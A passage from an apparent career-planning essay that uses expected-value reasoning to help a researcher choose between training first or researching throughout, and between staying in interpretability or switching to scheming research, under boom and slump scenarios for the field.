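| January 2030 | Research throughout | 3 | 3 |
| January 2030 | Train first | 2.75 | 4.4 |

Training does better only in the boom with the 2030 deadline, where it gains 1.4 researcher-years. In the slump with the same deadline, it loses 0.25. Each researcher-year is worth 3.4 times as much in the slump, so that loss is equivalent to about 0.85 researcher-years in the boom. The boom is also more than twice as likely, so training is the better choice for a 2030 deadline. If she thinks a deadline by January 2029 is much more likely than a later one, she should do research throughout.

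She also has to choose a subject. Suppose researchers will do 400 researcher-years on interpretability in the slump and 1,000 in the boom, but 100 on scheming in either case. The two subjects are equally important, but she specializes in interpretability and would at first be a fifth as productive on scheming. A year of her work on interpretability is then worth 1/400 in the slump and 1/1,000 in the boom, while a year on scheming is worth 1/500 in either case. She should stay with interpretability if she expects a slump and switch if she expects a boom.

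Switching is better in both scenarios if she would be more than a quarter as productive on scheming as she is in her current work, and staying is better in both if she would be less than a tenth as productive. She could roughly estimate her productivity on scheming by spending three months on a small project, which would probably help her more than trying again to forecast the size of the field.
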